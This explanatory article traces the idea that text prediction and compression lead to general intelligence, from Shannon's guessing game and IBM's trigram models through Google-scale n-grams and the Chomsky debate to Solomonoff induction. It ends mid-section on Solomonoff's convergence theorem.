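# Prediction and compression as a proposed route to general intelligence before large language models

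## How prediction, compression and intelligence are connected

Text prediction is the task of guessing the next letter or word of a text from the ones before it. Lossless compression is the task of shortening a file so that a program can restore the original exactly. In information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded at Bell Labs in 1948, the two tasks are equivalent, because a good predictor can be turned into a good compressor and vice versa. From about 1950, a minority of researchers argued that a machine that predicted or compressed text well enough would have to be generally intelligent, because almost anything a person knows can help in guessing how a text continues. Most of the field doubted or ignored this argument until after 2017, when large language models, neural networks that companies train to predict the next word over very large amounts of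 text, made it a practical matter.

### Scoring a predictor

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next character or word. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Speech recognisers have long used language models. Mahoney points out in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound about the same, so a recogniser needs a language model that gives the sensible phrase a higher probability.

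The usual score for a language model is its log loss, log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the character that came next. Lower scores are better, and the loss is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit when p is one half, and about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand. The average loss over a text is the cross-entropy, which researchers quote in bits per character when the model predicts characters.

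*Context based arithmetic coding*, from the Stanford Data Compression Class, illustrates how loss falls with context, using one model's predictions for the proverb "Actions speak louder than words". Given only "than", the model did not have "words" among its five most likely continuations. It gave "words" a probability of 30.4% after "louder than" and 96.5% after "Actions speak louder than", so the log loss fell from 1.72 bits to 0.05.

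Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy, and it gives the effective number of equally likely choices the model faces. A program with no information about English would spread its probability evenly over the 26 letters and the space, scoring log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits per character, a perplexity of 27. At 1 bit per character, the perplexity is 2. Speech researchers usually measure perplexity per word. An English word with its space averages about five and a half characters, so 1 bit per character is equivalent to a perplexity of about 45 per word.

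Either score is informative only on text the model has not already seen. In the Stanford notes, Meta's language model Llama-13B needed 0.874 bits per byte (roughly, per character) for a short story from 2023 but 0.200 for a Sherlock Holmes novel, because it had memorized the novel from its training data.

### From predictor to compressor and back

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Suppose a predictor gives the symbols A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at every step, and the text to encode is BACB, an example from Stanford Data Compression Class' *Arithmetic coding*. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities, so that A gets 0 to 0.3, B gets 0.3 to 0.8 and C gets 0.8 to 1. The first symbol is B, so the encoder keeps 0.3 to 0.8. The next symbol is A, so it divides that interval in the same proportions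 and keeps A's part. It repeats this step for each remaining symbol.

| Symbol | Probability | Stretch kept | Width | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.74 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.32 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.429 to 0.444 | 0.015 | 1.00 |

The final width, 0.015, is the product of the four probabilities, which is the probability the model gives to the whole text. To transmit the text, the encoder only has to send a number inside the final stretch, and a wider stretch takes fewer digits. Here seven binary digits are enough, because every number whose binary expansion begins 0.0110111 lies between 0.4297 and 0.4375, well inside the stretch. The log losses in the table add up to 6.06 bits, so the code is less than one bit longer than the predictor's total loss. In general the overhead is at most about two bits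 for an entire text, however long, which is negligible for a book.

The decoder follows the same steps. The number 0.4297 falls in B's part of the line, so the first symbol is B. Within 0.3 to 0.8 it falls in A's part, so the second is A. The decoder continues until it reaches the stated length or an end marker. The probabilities can change from symbol to symbol. A language model revises them after every character, and the decoder can do the same because it has already restored the earlier text and can run the same model on it. The encoder and decoder need exactly the same model in exactly the same state. The model must also never give a probability of zero to a symbol that then occurs, because that symbol's part of the line would have no length.

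A compressor can also predict, because a code length implies a probability. A length of L bits for a text implies a probability of 2 to the power −L. To predict the next letter, one can add each candidate and measure how much longer the compressed file becomes. If the text so far takes 1,000 bits, and adding "e" brings it to 1,002 and adding "q" to 1,006, the compressor has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/4 and "q" 1/64. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, in this way to continue half-finished images. The completions were much noisier than those of Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind. Prediction and compression are exactly equivalent for scoring existing text, but Delétang and colleagues warn that good compression does not strongly guarantee good continuations, because small errors accumulate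 when a program extends its own output.

The link to understanding is easiest to see in an extreme case. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, from a contest that pays for better compression of a Wikipedia file, asks the reader to imagine a thousand digits beginning 14159. Anyone who takes them for noise can neither shorten them nor guess the next one. Anyone who recognises π can do both, since a short program prints as many digits as one likes. (The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute.)

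### Shannon's guessing game

English can be compressed only down to its entropy, the smallest average number of bits per letter that any code could reach. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon first estimated this limit from letter frequencies. With an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, the frequencies of single letters give 4.03 bits per letter, pairs give 3.32, and triples give about 3.1. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer runs, and English also has regularities that extend over whole sentences. He therefore turned to people, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language has an enormous knowledge of its statistics.

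The subject guesses the first letter of a passage without seeing any of it. In the simpler version of the game, the experimenter reveals the right letter after a miss and the subject moves on to the next. One subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly this way, with the misses mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. In the fuller version, the subject keeps guessing until right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. On a passage that opens "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", the "r" of "reverse" took fifteen guesses and the "v" seventeen, but the letters after the "v" took very few. Over the passage's 102 symbols, the subject needed one guess 79 times and more than five only eight times.

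Shannon saw that the row of guess numbers holds the same information as the text. A mathematically identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the text from the numbers. This is a compressor that uses a person as its predictor. *Meet LLMc* (Kasikci, Pan and Wu, 2025) presents a compressor that works the same way with a language model as its predictor. The program stores the rank of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's list of guesses.

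From the guess numbers alone nobody can tell how sure the subject was, and so they give a range for the entropy and no single value. Suppose that a subject is right at the first guess 80% of the time, at the second 10% and at the third 10%. One sort of text that would produce this record has the same odds, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, at every position. It costs 0.92 bits per letter. Another sort is completely predictable at 70% of positions and a three-way toss-up at the other 30%, which costs 0.3 × log₂ 3, or 0.48 bits. Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser the entropy H always lies between two such extremes. Writing qᵢ for the share of letters found at the i-th guess:

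$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i}$$

For the main experiment, Shannon drew a hundred short samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and added a test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. In that test, the subject's first guess at the next letter was right 80 times in 100, and the lower and upper bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter.

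Shannon's figure became a benchmark for machines, although it rested on only a hundred guesses and he warned of considerable sampling error. His lower bound assumes an ideal guesser, but rough calculations persuaded him that human errors did not invalidate it. His alphabet had no capitals or punctuation, which by Mahoney's estimate add about a quarter of a bit per character for most strong compressors, so modern scores on ordinary text are not directly comparable with his.

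Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, objected that Shannon's bounds do not, except in degenerate cases, converge to the true entropy, however long the text. They had subjects bet on the next symbol instead of guessing it. The subject divides a stake among the 27 symbols, and the house pays 27 times the amount placed on the correct one. Placing a fraction b of the money on the correct symbol multiplies it by 27b, so the growth of the money directly reflects the subject's probabilities. If the subject has S times the original stake after n symbols, the entropy estimate is log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S bits per character. An estimate of 1.3 bits means the money grew about elevenfold per symbol on average.

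Cover and King estimated the entropy of English by having subjects bet on the next character of a text. Kontoyiannis (1997) reports in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles* that individual subjects' results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, and that pooling their bets gave 1.25 to 1.35. Mahoney thinks Cover and King's estimate is too high, because people overrate unlikely events when they gamble and each such misjudgement adds bits. The text may also have been atypical, since it was only 75 characters from one sentence of a biography of Jefferson. When Kontoyiannis ran a string-matching estimator on five sentences by Jane Austen, his estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits per character.

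### What the hard guesses require

Guessing "u" after "q" takes almost no intelligence, but other guesses take more. To illustrate this, the Hutter Prize organisers removed twelve words from a passage in a Wikipedia article on markup languages, the codes that structure web pages. In one place a character "can be ___ by a series of characters". The missing word is "represented", and the grammar of the sentence rules out most other words. Another gap, "of which there are ___ types", is followed by a list with two entries, so the reader has to count them to fill in "two". (A program that reads from left to right sees the number first, and should then expect the list to stop after the second entry.) The article's opening, "In ___, HTML and XML documents", is missing "SGML", which only someone who knows about markup languages is likely to supply.

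People can also use the start of a book to predict the rest of it. Kontoyiannis, asking why people predicted text so much better than the programs of the 1990s, observed that readers of a book that begins with "The Bible" can be fairly sure it will never mention "non-differential manifolds", while a program that only counts short runs of words still has to assign the phrase some probability. He quotes Thomas Cover, of the betting experiment, as saying that a computer that compresses text as well as the best human should count as understanding it.

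Nobody had measured how many fewer bits a text would take to encode if the predictor understood it. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases are easy to learn and recur in every line, whereas a guess that depends on arithmetic or a character's motives may come up once a page. Kontoyiannis left open how much a message's description could be shortened by understanding it. If the reduction is very small, a program could get close to the human score with almost no understanding, and the interesting differences between models would be in the second or third decimal place.

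### Three separate claims

People who connect prediction with intelligence have meant at least three different things by it, and arguments for one are often used to support another.

The weakest claim is the measurement claim, that better text compression shows greater understanding. It could be true even if the sufficiency claim, that a good enough text predictor would be generally intelligent, is false. A vocabulary test ranks readers fairly well, but a perfect score does not show that someone can manage a hospital. Similarly, a compression score might accurately track understanding of text but miss abilities that text never exercises. Mahoney, who believes the sufficiency claim, concedes that nobody learns to swim or to recognise a particular face from words, but replies that no conversation could test for those skills either.

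Even if the sufficiency claim is true, the route claim, that improving prediction is the practical way to build general intelligence, could be false. Good enough prediction might need a computer that no one can afford, and no computer at all can run the ideal predictors described in theory. Some other method might also reach general intelligence sooner and at lower cost. Mahoney answered "That is not known" to the question of whether his own compression benchmark would lead to AI. He added that solving the language model would still leave the work of gathering the knowledge that a particular application needs.

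The route claim does not depend on the sufficiency claim either. Prediction might supply most of what a general intelligence needs, while another kind of training adds the rest, such as the ability to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An engineer could then be right to work almost entirely on prediction, even though no predictor would be generally intelligent by itself.

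## Word-counting language models and the case for more data, 1975–2012

Engineers first used language models widely in speech recognition. IBM set up a speech group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist on leave from Cornell, soon took charge of it. Jelinek (2009) writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company feared computers would become fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and somebody suggested that recognising speech would use a great deal of computing. Over the next forty years, this work gave the first real evidence of how much a program can do by predicting text, and of how much it improves with more text to learn from.

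### Speech as a noisy channel

Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, and they treated speech as a message sent over a noisy channel. The speaker chooses a string of words W. The voice, the microphone and the signal processing turn W into an acoustic record A, and the recogniser has to find the W that is most probable given A. Nobody can estimate that probability directly, because almost every recording is new. Bayes' rule replaces it with P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A), and since P(A) is the same for every candidate, the recogniser can ignore it:

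$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\, P(W)$$

The first factor is the acoustic model, the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. The second is the language model, the probability that someone would say W. IBM's group coined both terms, as well as "perplexity".

In the earlier example, suppose the acoustic model assigns the recording twice as high a probability under "reckon eyes peach" as under "recognize speech", while the language model assigns "recognize speech" 100,000 times the probability of "reckon eyes peach". Multiplying the two probabilities for each phrase favours "recognize speech" by 50,000 to one.

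James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, had built a similar speech recogniser called Dragon. *The DRAGON system* (Baker, 1975) describes using a single kind of probabilistic model for every source of knowledge, which let the system work even when individual sources made many errors. Most of its rivals in a speech programme funded by ARPA, the US defence research agency, relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. Jelinek thought Dragon was clearly the best system in the programme. *Continuous speech recognition by statistical methods* (Jelinek, 1976) sets out IBM's own version, with statistical models of both the speaker and the acoustic processor.

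The earliest IBM experiments used sentences from a small artificial grammar, so the group knew P(W) exactly. The grammar had a perplexity of about 7, compared with about 2 for the ARPA task. Around 1978 the group moved to real English and had to estimate P(W). The sentences came from IBM's internal correspondence and had a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist attached to the group, had told them, "I will just make a little grammar," but he never did. The group instead counted word triples, as John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, had suggested.

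### Counting triples, and the problem of zeros

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. With n = 3, a trigram model, the estimate is a ratio of two counts:

$$P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \approx \frac{C(w_1 w_2 w_3)}{C(w_1 w_2)}$$

If a corpus of 10 million words contains "stock market" 200 times and "stock market fell" 20 times, the model gives "fell" a probability of 0.1 after "stock market", a log loss of 3.3 bits. If "stock market wobbled" never occurs, the model gives "wobbled" a probability of zero, and the recogniser must get the sentence wrong when a speaker says it, however clear the recording.

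*Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reports that after a program had collected every three-word sequence, or triple, in 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the triples in new articles from the same source were missing from its collection. This happens because there are so many possible triples. With the rough figure of 100,000 English words in *using google as language model* (2006), there are 10 billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples.

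The remedy is smoothing, which takes some probability away from the sequences the model has seen and gives it to those it has not. IBM's first method mixed the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter contexts. The table continues the example, with weights of 0.6 for the trigram, 0.3 for the pair and 0.1 for the single word. (All the counts are invented.)

| Next word | After "stock market" | After "market" | In the whole corpus | Mixed probability | Log loss |
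|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fell | 20 of 200 | 50 of 1,000 | 2,000 of 10 million | 0.075 | 3.7 bits |
| wobbled | 0 of 200 | 2 of 1,000 | 50 of 10 million | 0.0006 | 10.7 bits |

"Wobbled" now takes 10.7 bits to encode instead of an infinite number, but "fell" takes 0.4 bits more than before. Engineers choose the weights by testing on text left out of the counts. They can also give the trigram more weight when its context is common, because its counts are then reliable.

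Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney improved on this in 1995 by changing the counts used for shorter contexts. In a newspaper corpus, "Francisco" might occur 500 times, nearly always after "San", while "umbrella" occurs 60 times after 40 different words. Ordinary frequency wrongly makes "Francisco" about eight times as likely as "umbrella" in a context the model has never seen. Kneser–Ney smoothing instead counts the number of different words that each word has followed, so "umbrella" scores 40 and "Francisco" about 1. The method also subtracts a fixed discount, somewhat less than one, from every nonzero count, which frees probability to redistribute. In the late 1990s, Stanley Chen and Joshua Goodman compared the main smoothing methods on several corpora and on training sets of widely varying sizes. They found that Kneser–Ney and their own refinement of it performed best in almost every case.

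The ranking of methods depended on having room to store all the counts. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) shows that Kneser–Ney models deteriorated very quickly when Google cut them to less than a tenth of their size. Returning to an older method, devised by Slava Katz at IBM, reduced word errors in voice search by 10%.

### A trigram model of all printed English

In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, five IBM researchers (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) measured a trigram model in bits per character, the scale Shannon had used for people. They counted word triples in 583 million words of news reports, legal depositions, parliamentary debates, encyclopedias and office correspondence. They tested the model on the Brown Corpus, about a million words from 500 documents first printed in 1961, which they had kept out of the training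 text. The model had to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals and punctuation. It first predicted a word from a vocabulary of 293,181 entries, then its spelling if the word was unknown, then its capitals, then the spacing.

The result was 1.75 bits per character. Choosing the words accounted for 1.61 bits, and spelling, capitals and spacing for the other 0.14. The figure is an upper bound on the entropy of English, because no model's average log loss can fall below the true entropy of its source in the long run. Shannon's experiments with a human guesser had given bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits, on a simpler alphabet. Brown and colleagues considered their figure statistically more reliable because their test text had almost six million characters, but they thought people probably predict English better than their model did.

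They also compared the model with file compressors. The standard Unix program of the time needed 4.43 bits per character on the same corpus, and a better adaptive scheme needed 4.20. The comparison favours the trigram model, though, because it had been trained on more than 500 times as much text as the test contained, whereas an ordinary compressor builds its statistics from the file alone. Anyone restoring the file would also need the trigram model's whole table of counts.

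Brown and colleagues called the trigram idea "almost moronic". They wrote that it captures local word order "by sheer force of numbers" but leaves meaning, discourse and sentence-wide grammar untouched. They proposed the Brown Corpus as a standard test and expected that linguists' work on these subjects would soon lower their estimate of the entropy of English. Jelinek's group at IBM had already commissioned the University of Lancaster in 1987 to mark the grammatical structure of a large body of English, because they were sure that a grammatical model would beat a trigram.

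Grammar helped IBM's researchers less than they had hoped. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not improve their predictions. Decision trees, which use automatically selected questions about the preceding words, did improve them, but too little to justify the extra complexity. Rosenfeld reports that the first decision-tree model, which looked back over 20 words and took many months to train, reduced perplexity by 4% against a trigram model, and by a further 9% when mixed with one.

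### More text or better methods

Around 2000, counting more text became a practical second answer to the trigram's weaknesses. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) grew out of an effort at Microsoft to build a better grammar checker in limited time. Banko and Brill could invent a new learning algorithm, design better inputs for an existing one, or train an existing one on far more text, and they tried more text first.

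In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal", when the word was blanked out of a sentence. They trained four standard learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times the largest corpus previously used for the problem, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training data. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the training size, all the way to a billion words. Even the method that looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap kept improving.

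Combining the methods by vote, a popular technique at the time, helped when the training text was small. Beyond a million words it helped little, and on the largest corpora it reduced accuracy. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should spend less effort comparing methods on small corpora and more on building large ones.

The experiment depended on the fact that the right answers were free. Any well-edited text already contains the correct choice between "then" and "than", so nobody has to label anything. For tasks where this was not so, Banko and Brill tried letting programs label the text themselves. Ten classifiers, trained on different samples of a one-million-word corpus, labelled further text, and the researchers added the cases on which all ten agreed. The gains soon ran out:

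| Training text | Accuracy, "then"/"than" | Accuracy, "among"/"between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| plus 10 million words, machine labels | 96.2% | 83.4% |
| plus 100 million words, machine labels | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| plus 500 million words, machine labels | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8% | 90.2% |

In Banko and Brill's experiments, more text kept helping only as long as it came with correct answers. In next-word prediction, any text provides the correct answer for every word, because it shows which word came next. This is the strongest reason to think their result would carry over to language models, though they studied a classification task and did not draw that conclusion themselves.

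Google took n-gram counting much further. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored as many as 300 billion n-grams across many machines. A translation program, like a recogniser, looks for the English sentence that best explains its input, in this case a foreign sentence, and P(W) keeps the English fluent. Kneser–Ney smoothing required a lot of computation at this scale, so they used a much cruder rule called Stupid Backoff. Heafield, in *Language Modeling*, illustrates it with the unseen phrase "in the Ugrasena". The program drops the first word, finds that "the Ugrasena" does occur, and uses its share of all the occurrences of "the", about two in a billion. Brants and colleagues also multiplied by 0.4 each time they dropped a word. The results do not add up to one, so they are scores rather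 than probabilities, but their quality came close to Kneser–Ney's as the training data grew. Translation improved by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the data, even at 2 trillion tokens.

When each doubling of the training text brings the same gain, each further gain needs as much new text as all the earlier ones together. *Voice Search Language Modeling* (Chelba, 2011) compares models trained on the same 230 billion words of Google search queries. Those that stored more entries predicted better, as measured by lower perplexity. A trigram table pruned to 15 million entries had a perplexity of 190, and the unpruned table, with 7.7 billion entries, had 132. A table of five-word sequences, with 12.7 billion entries, had 108.

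*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009), by three Google researchers, is the best-known statement of the case for more data. It compares the Brown Corpus with a collection that Google released in 2006, which gives the frequencies of sequences of up to five words that occur at least 40 times in a trillion words of web text. The cutoff made the counts unsuitable for Kneser–Ney smoothing. The web text is unannotated and full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but it is a million times larger than the Brown Corpus. Halevy and colleagues wrote that the first lesson of learning at web scale is to use the large-scale data that already exist instead of hoping for annotations. For example, a system can learn which words are related in meaning from search queries and the results people get for them. They observed that physics has short equations, while an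 incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, and that language may never have an elegant theory.

### Chomsky's objections and the replies

Many linguists thought that counting words would never work, however much text was counted. When Jelinek's group submitted its first results on statistical translation to the Coling conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that researchers had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950.

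The argument behind this attitude goes back to Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Any speaker of English can tell that the first is grammatical but meaningless and the second is ungrammatical. Chomsky argued that, because presumably neither had ever occurred in English, any statistical model of grammaticality would have to rule out both. In a 1969 essay on the philosopher W. V. Quine he went further, calling the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless" under any known interpretation.

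He also argued against models with a fixed window, because a word in English can depend on another arbitrarily far back. In "The dogs that chased the postman were tired", the verb is plural because of "dogs", but a trigram model chooses that verb from "the postman" alone and will prefer "was". Widening the window doesn't solve the problem, because a speaker can always insert another clause and put the two words further apart.

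Smoothing weakens the first argument, since a smoothed model gives different probabilities to different unseen sentences. Fernando Pereira, later one of the three authors of the Google article, worked out Chomsky's own example in a paper of 2000, *Formal Grammar and Information Theory*. His model looks only at the previous word, but it goes through 16 hidden classes that it learns from the text:

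$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} P(c \mid w_1)\, P(w_2 \mid c)$$

Even if "green ideas" never appears in the training text, "green" appears before many words used like "ideas", so the model gives the pair a reasonable probability. Trained on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Peter Norvig, another of the three, later repeated the test with a cruder model. He trained it on books published between 1800 and 1954 so that the text could not include quotations of Chomsky's sentence, and still got a ratio of about 10,000.

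Pereira's result refutes the claim that a statistical model must treat all unseen sentences alike. It is much weaker evidence that such a model knows grammar. Comparing the probabilities of one good sentence and one very bad one is an easy test, and a model that looks back only one word would fail on the example of the dogs and the postman.

Chomsky again criticised statistical models of language at an MIT symposium in 2011. He allowed that they had had some successes, along with many failures, but he objected that their builders defined success as a close approximation to unanalysed data, a notion he thought was new in the history of science. In an interview with *The Atlantic* the next year, he compared this approach to replacing physics with endless videotapes of what happens outside the window, from which a computer could predict quite well what would happen next.

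Norvig replied in a 2011 essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He pointed out that search engines, speech recognition and machine translation all depended on trained probabilistic models, and that science has always involved describing facts accurately as well as explaining them. He accepted that models with a fixed window cannot represent dependencies of unlimited length, but denied that this was a flaw of probabilistic models in general, since a grammar can have probabilities too.

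Chomsky was right about the limits of a fixed window of words, and Norvig agreed with him. They still disagree about what linguists can learn from a model, and would even if a model predicted perfectly. That disagreement is largely irrelevant to whether a good predictor would be intelligent, because a machine could understand English very well without anybody understanding how it works.

### What the builders expected, and why counting levelled off

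In a 2000 survey of twenty years of language modelling, Rosenfeld, of Carnegie Mellon, defined the field's purpose as improving applications such as speech recognition, translation and spelling correction. He considered the final test of a language model to be the error rate of the program that used it. His rule of thumb was that a 5% cut in perplexity made no practical difference, a 10–20% cut usually helped, and a 30% cut was rare. He was making only a very modest claim for better prediction, that it shows a model will be more useful to a recogniser.

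Rosenfeld knew that prediction draws on understanding. In the 1980s IBM ran experiments in Shannon's style, asking people to predict or correct text, and later groups ran similar ones. People easily beat the models, apparently by reasoning about the language, the subject and the everyday world. Rosenfeld took this as evidence of what the models lacked. He did not suggest that a program that closed the gap would have learned to reason, or that closing it was a way to build a thinking machine. Jelinek was no bolder in 2009, when he wrote that speech recognition and translation were still very far from solved and that students entering the field need not worry about running out of problems.

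Rosenfeld also reports that progress was leveling off. According to an informal IBM estimate, two-word models stopped improving after several hundred million words of training text, and three-word models would stop within a few billion. Researchers already had that much text of several kinds. Brants and colleagues got past this limit by counting longer sequences, but the number of possible sequences grows far faster than the supply of text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ five-word sequences, and 2 trillion tokens can contain only a minute fraction of them.

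N-gram models also make poor use of their training data because they treat the vocabulary as a list of unrelated entries. Rosenfeld remarks that in such a model "bank" is no closer to "loan" than it is to "Brazil". Training on a million sentences about loans therefore does not improve the model's predictions about mortgages. For the same reason, the models transferred badly from one kind of text to another. The perplexity of a model trained on Dow Jones newswire doubled when it was tested on Associated Press stories from the same period. For modeling casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcribed calls were more useful training data than 140 million words of television and radio news.

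Rosenfeld's main proposal was to have people supply the missing knowledge, for example by encoding experts' beliefs about which words are alike as a prior that data could overrule. He also described a method closer to later work, which tabulated which words occur in which documents and compressed the table to 100 to 150 dimensions, so that words used in similar documents ended up close together. Added to an n-gram model, it cut perplexity by 30% compared with a trigram baseline. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a neural language model that learned a position of this kind for every word as it learned to predict the next one.

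### Word counts beside transformers

Since 2017 most large language models have been transformers, neural networks that can use thousands of preceding words at once, and researchers can now measure how much of their ability plain counts would reproduce. For *Infini-gram* (2024), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built the largest n-gram model so far from 5 trillion tokens, a training set of the size that companies use for transformers. They sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, instead of storing a table of counts, so that a quick search finds every occurrence of a phrase of any length. To predict the next token, the program finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the corpus and bases its prediction on what came after it there.

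This program guessed the next token correctly 47% of the time, and mixing its predictions with those of a neural model reduced the neural model's perplexity considerably. However, it generated text poorly. In early trials, an odd match would take the passage off topic, a weakness Delétang and colleagues had warned of in compressors.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind trained small transformers and looked for a simple counting rule, such as "use the last three words but ignore the middle one", that would match each prediction. The best rule for each prediction had the same top choice as the transformer 79% of the time on a set of simple children's stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. These figures overstate how well counting alone can match a transformer, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the transformer's answer,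 and counting does not show which rule to use.

Counting handles the large part of next-word prediction that is local and repetitive, and the models differ on the rest. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) closed with two pieces of advice, of which only the first lasted. The first was to choose a method that can learn from unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it. Every large language model does this, and later work on scaling laws measured the benefit. The second was to keep all the data in a nonparametric model, roughly a store of examples or counts that grows with the text, instead of summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. Transformers do summarise trillions of words in a fixed number of parameters, far too few to hold the text verbatim, so they have to find regularities that many sentences share.

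## Solomonoff's universal predictor and Hutter's AIXI

An n-gram model finds only one kind of pattern, short runs of words that recur. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, described a predictor that can find any pattern a computer program can produce. No computer can run it, but Solomonoff proved a limit on its total error. Around 2000 Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, combined Solomonoff's predictor with a theory of decisions to define an ideal agent called AIXI. Their work is the most rigorous attempt to connect prediction with intelligence, and it also shows that an intelligent agent needs a way to make decisions as well as predictions.

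### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff's predictor favours simple explanations, and its measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here p is a program written in bits, ℓ(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, a computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string made by a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Most strings are like this because there are far fewer short files than long ones. According to the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, less than 0.4% of all files can be compressed by even one byte.

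The choice of U matters little for long strings. Any machine of this kind can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to a string's complexity.

Mahoney gives a short proof that no program can compute K for every string. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. That program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, but it would print a string that no program that short can print. A program can still approach K from above. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*, Hutter describes running all programs side by side and keeping the shortest one that has printed the data. The search eventually reaches the shortest program, but nobody can know that it has, because an even shorter program may still be running.

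### Averaging over programs

One way to predict is to find the shortest program that prints the data so far and let it continue. After a hundred 1s, the shortest program is a loop that prints 1 forever, so the prediction is another 1. Solomonoff kept the longer programs as well, since the shortest may turn out to be wrong, but he halved a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The probability of a string x is then

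$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. Since 2 to the power −ℓ(p) is the chance of writing program p by flipping a coin for each bit, M(x) is the chance that a machine running a random program prints something that starts with x. The probability that a 0 comes next is M(x0)/M(x), with a small correction because some programs stop printing. Researchers call this method Solomonoff induction.

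Suppose the data are 010101 and only four programs, with invented lengths, print strings that begin this way.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 14 bits | 1/16,384 | 1 |
| Print 0101011 forever | 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 1 |

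The programs that continue with 0 have 34/37 of the total weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 92%. If the next bit is 0, the two programs that predicted a 1 are eliminated. The remaining two both continue with a 1, but their predictions differ after that, and the plain alternation has 16 times the weight of the other program. In the full sum, infinitely many longer programs remain, so the predictions never reach complete certainty.

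The example also shows why the predictor makes few mistakes. The program that prints 01 forever stays in the sum for as long as the alternation lasts, so M never falls below 1/1,024. The total log loss is log₂(1/M), so it never exceeds 10 bits, the length of that program, however long the sequence runs. The predictor loses more than one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability below one half, so this can happen at most nine times. In general, the predictor's total loss on a string is at most the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Combined with an arithmetic coder, the predictor would compress any file to about the length of the shortest program that prints it.

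### The 1978 convergence theorem

Most real sequences involve chance. Call the true probabilities μ, which might describe a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his predictor's probabilities approach those of μ, provided that some program can compute μ. For a sequence of 0s and 1s:

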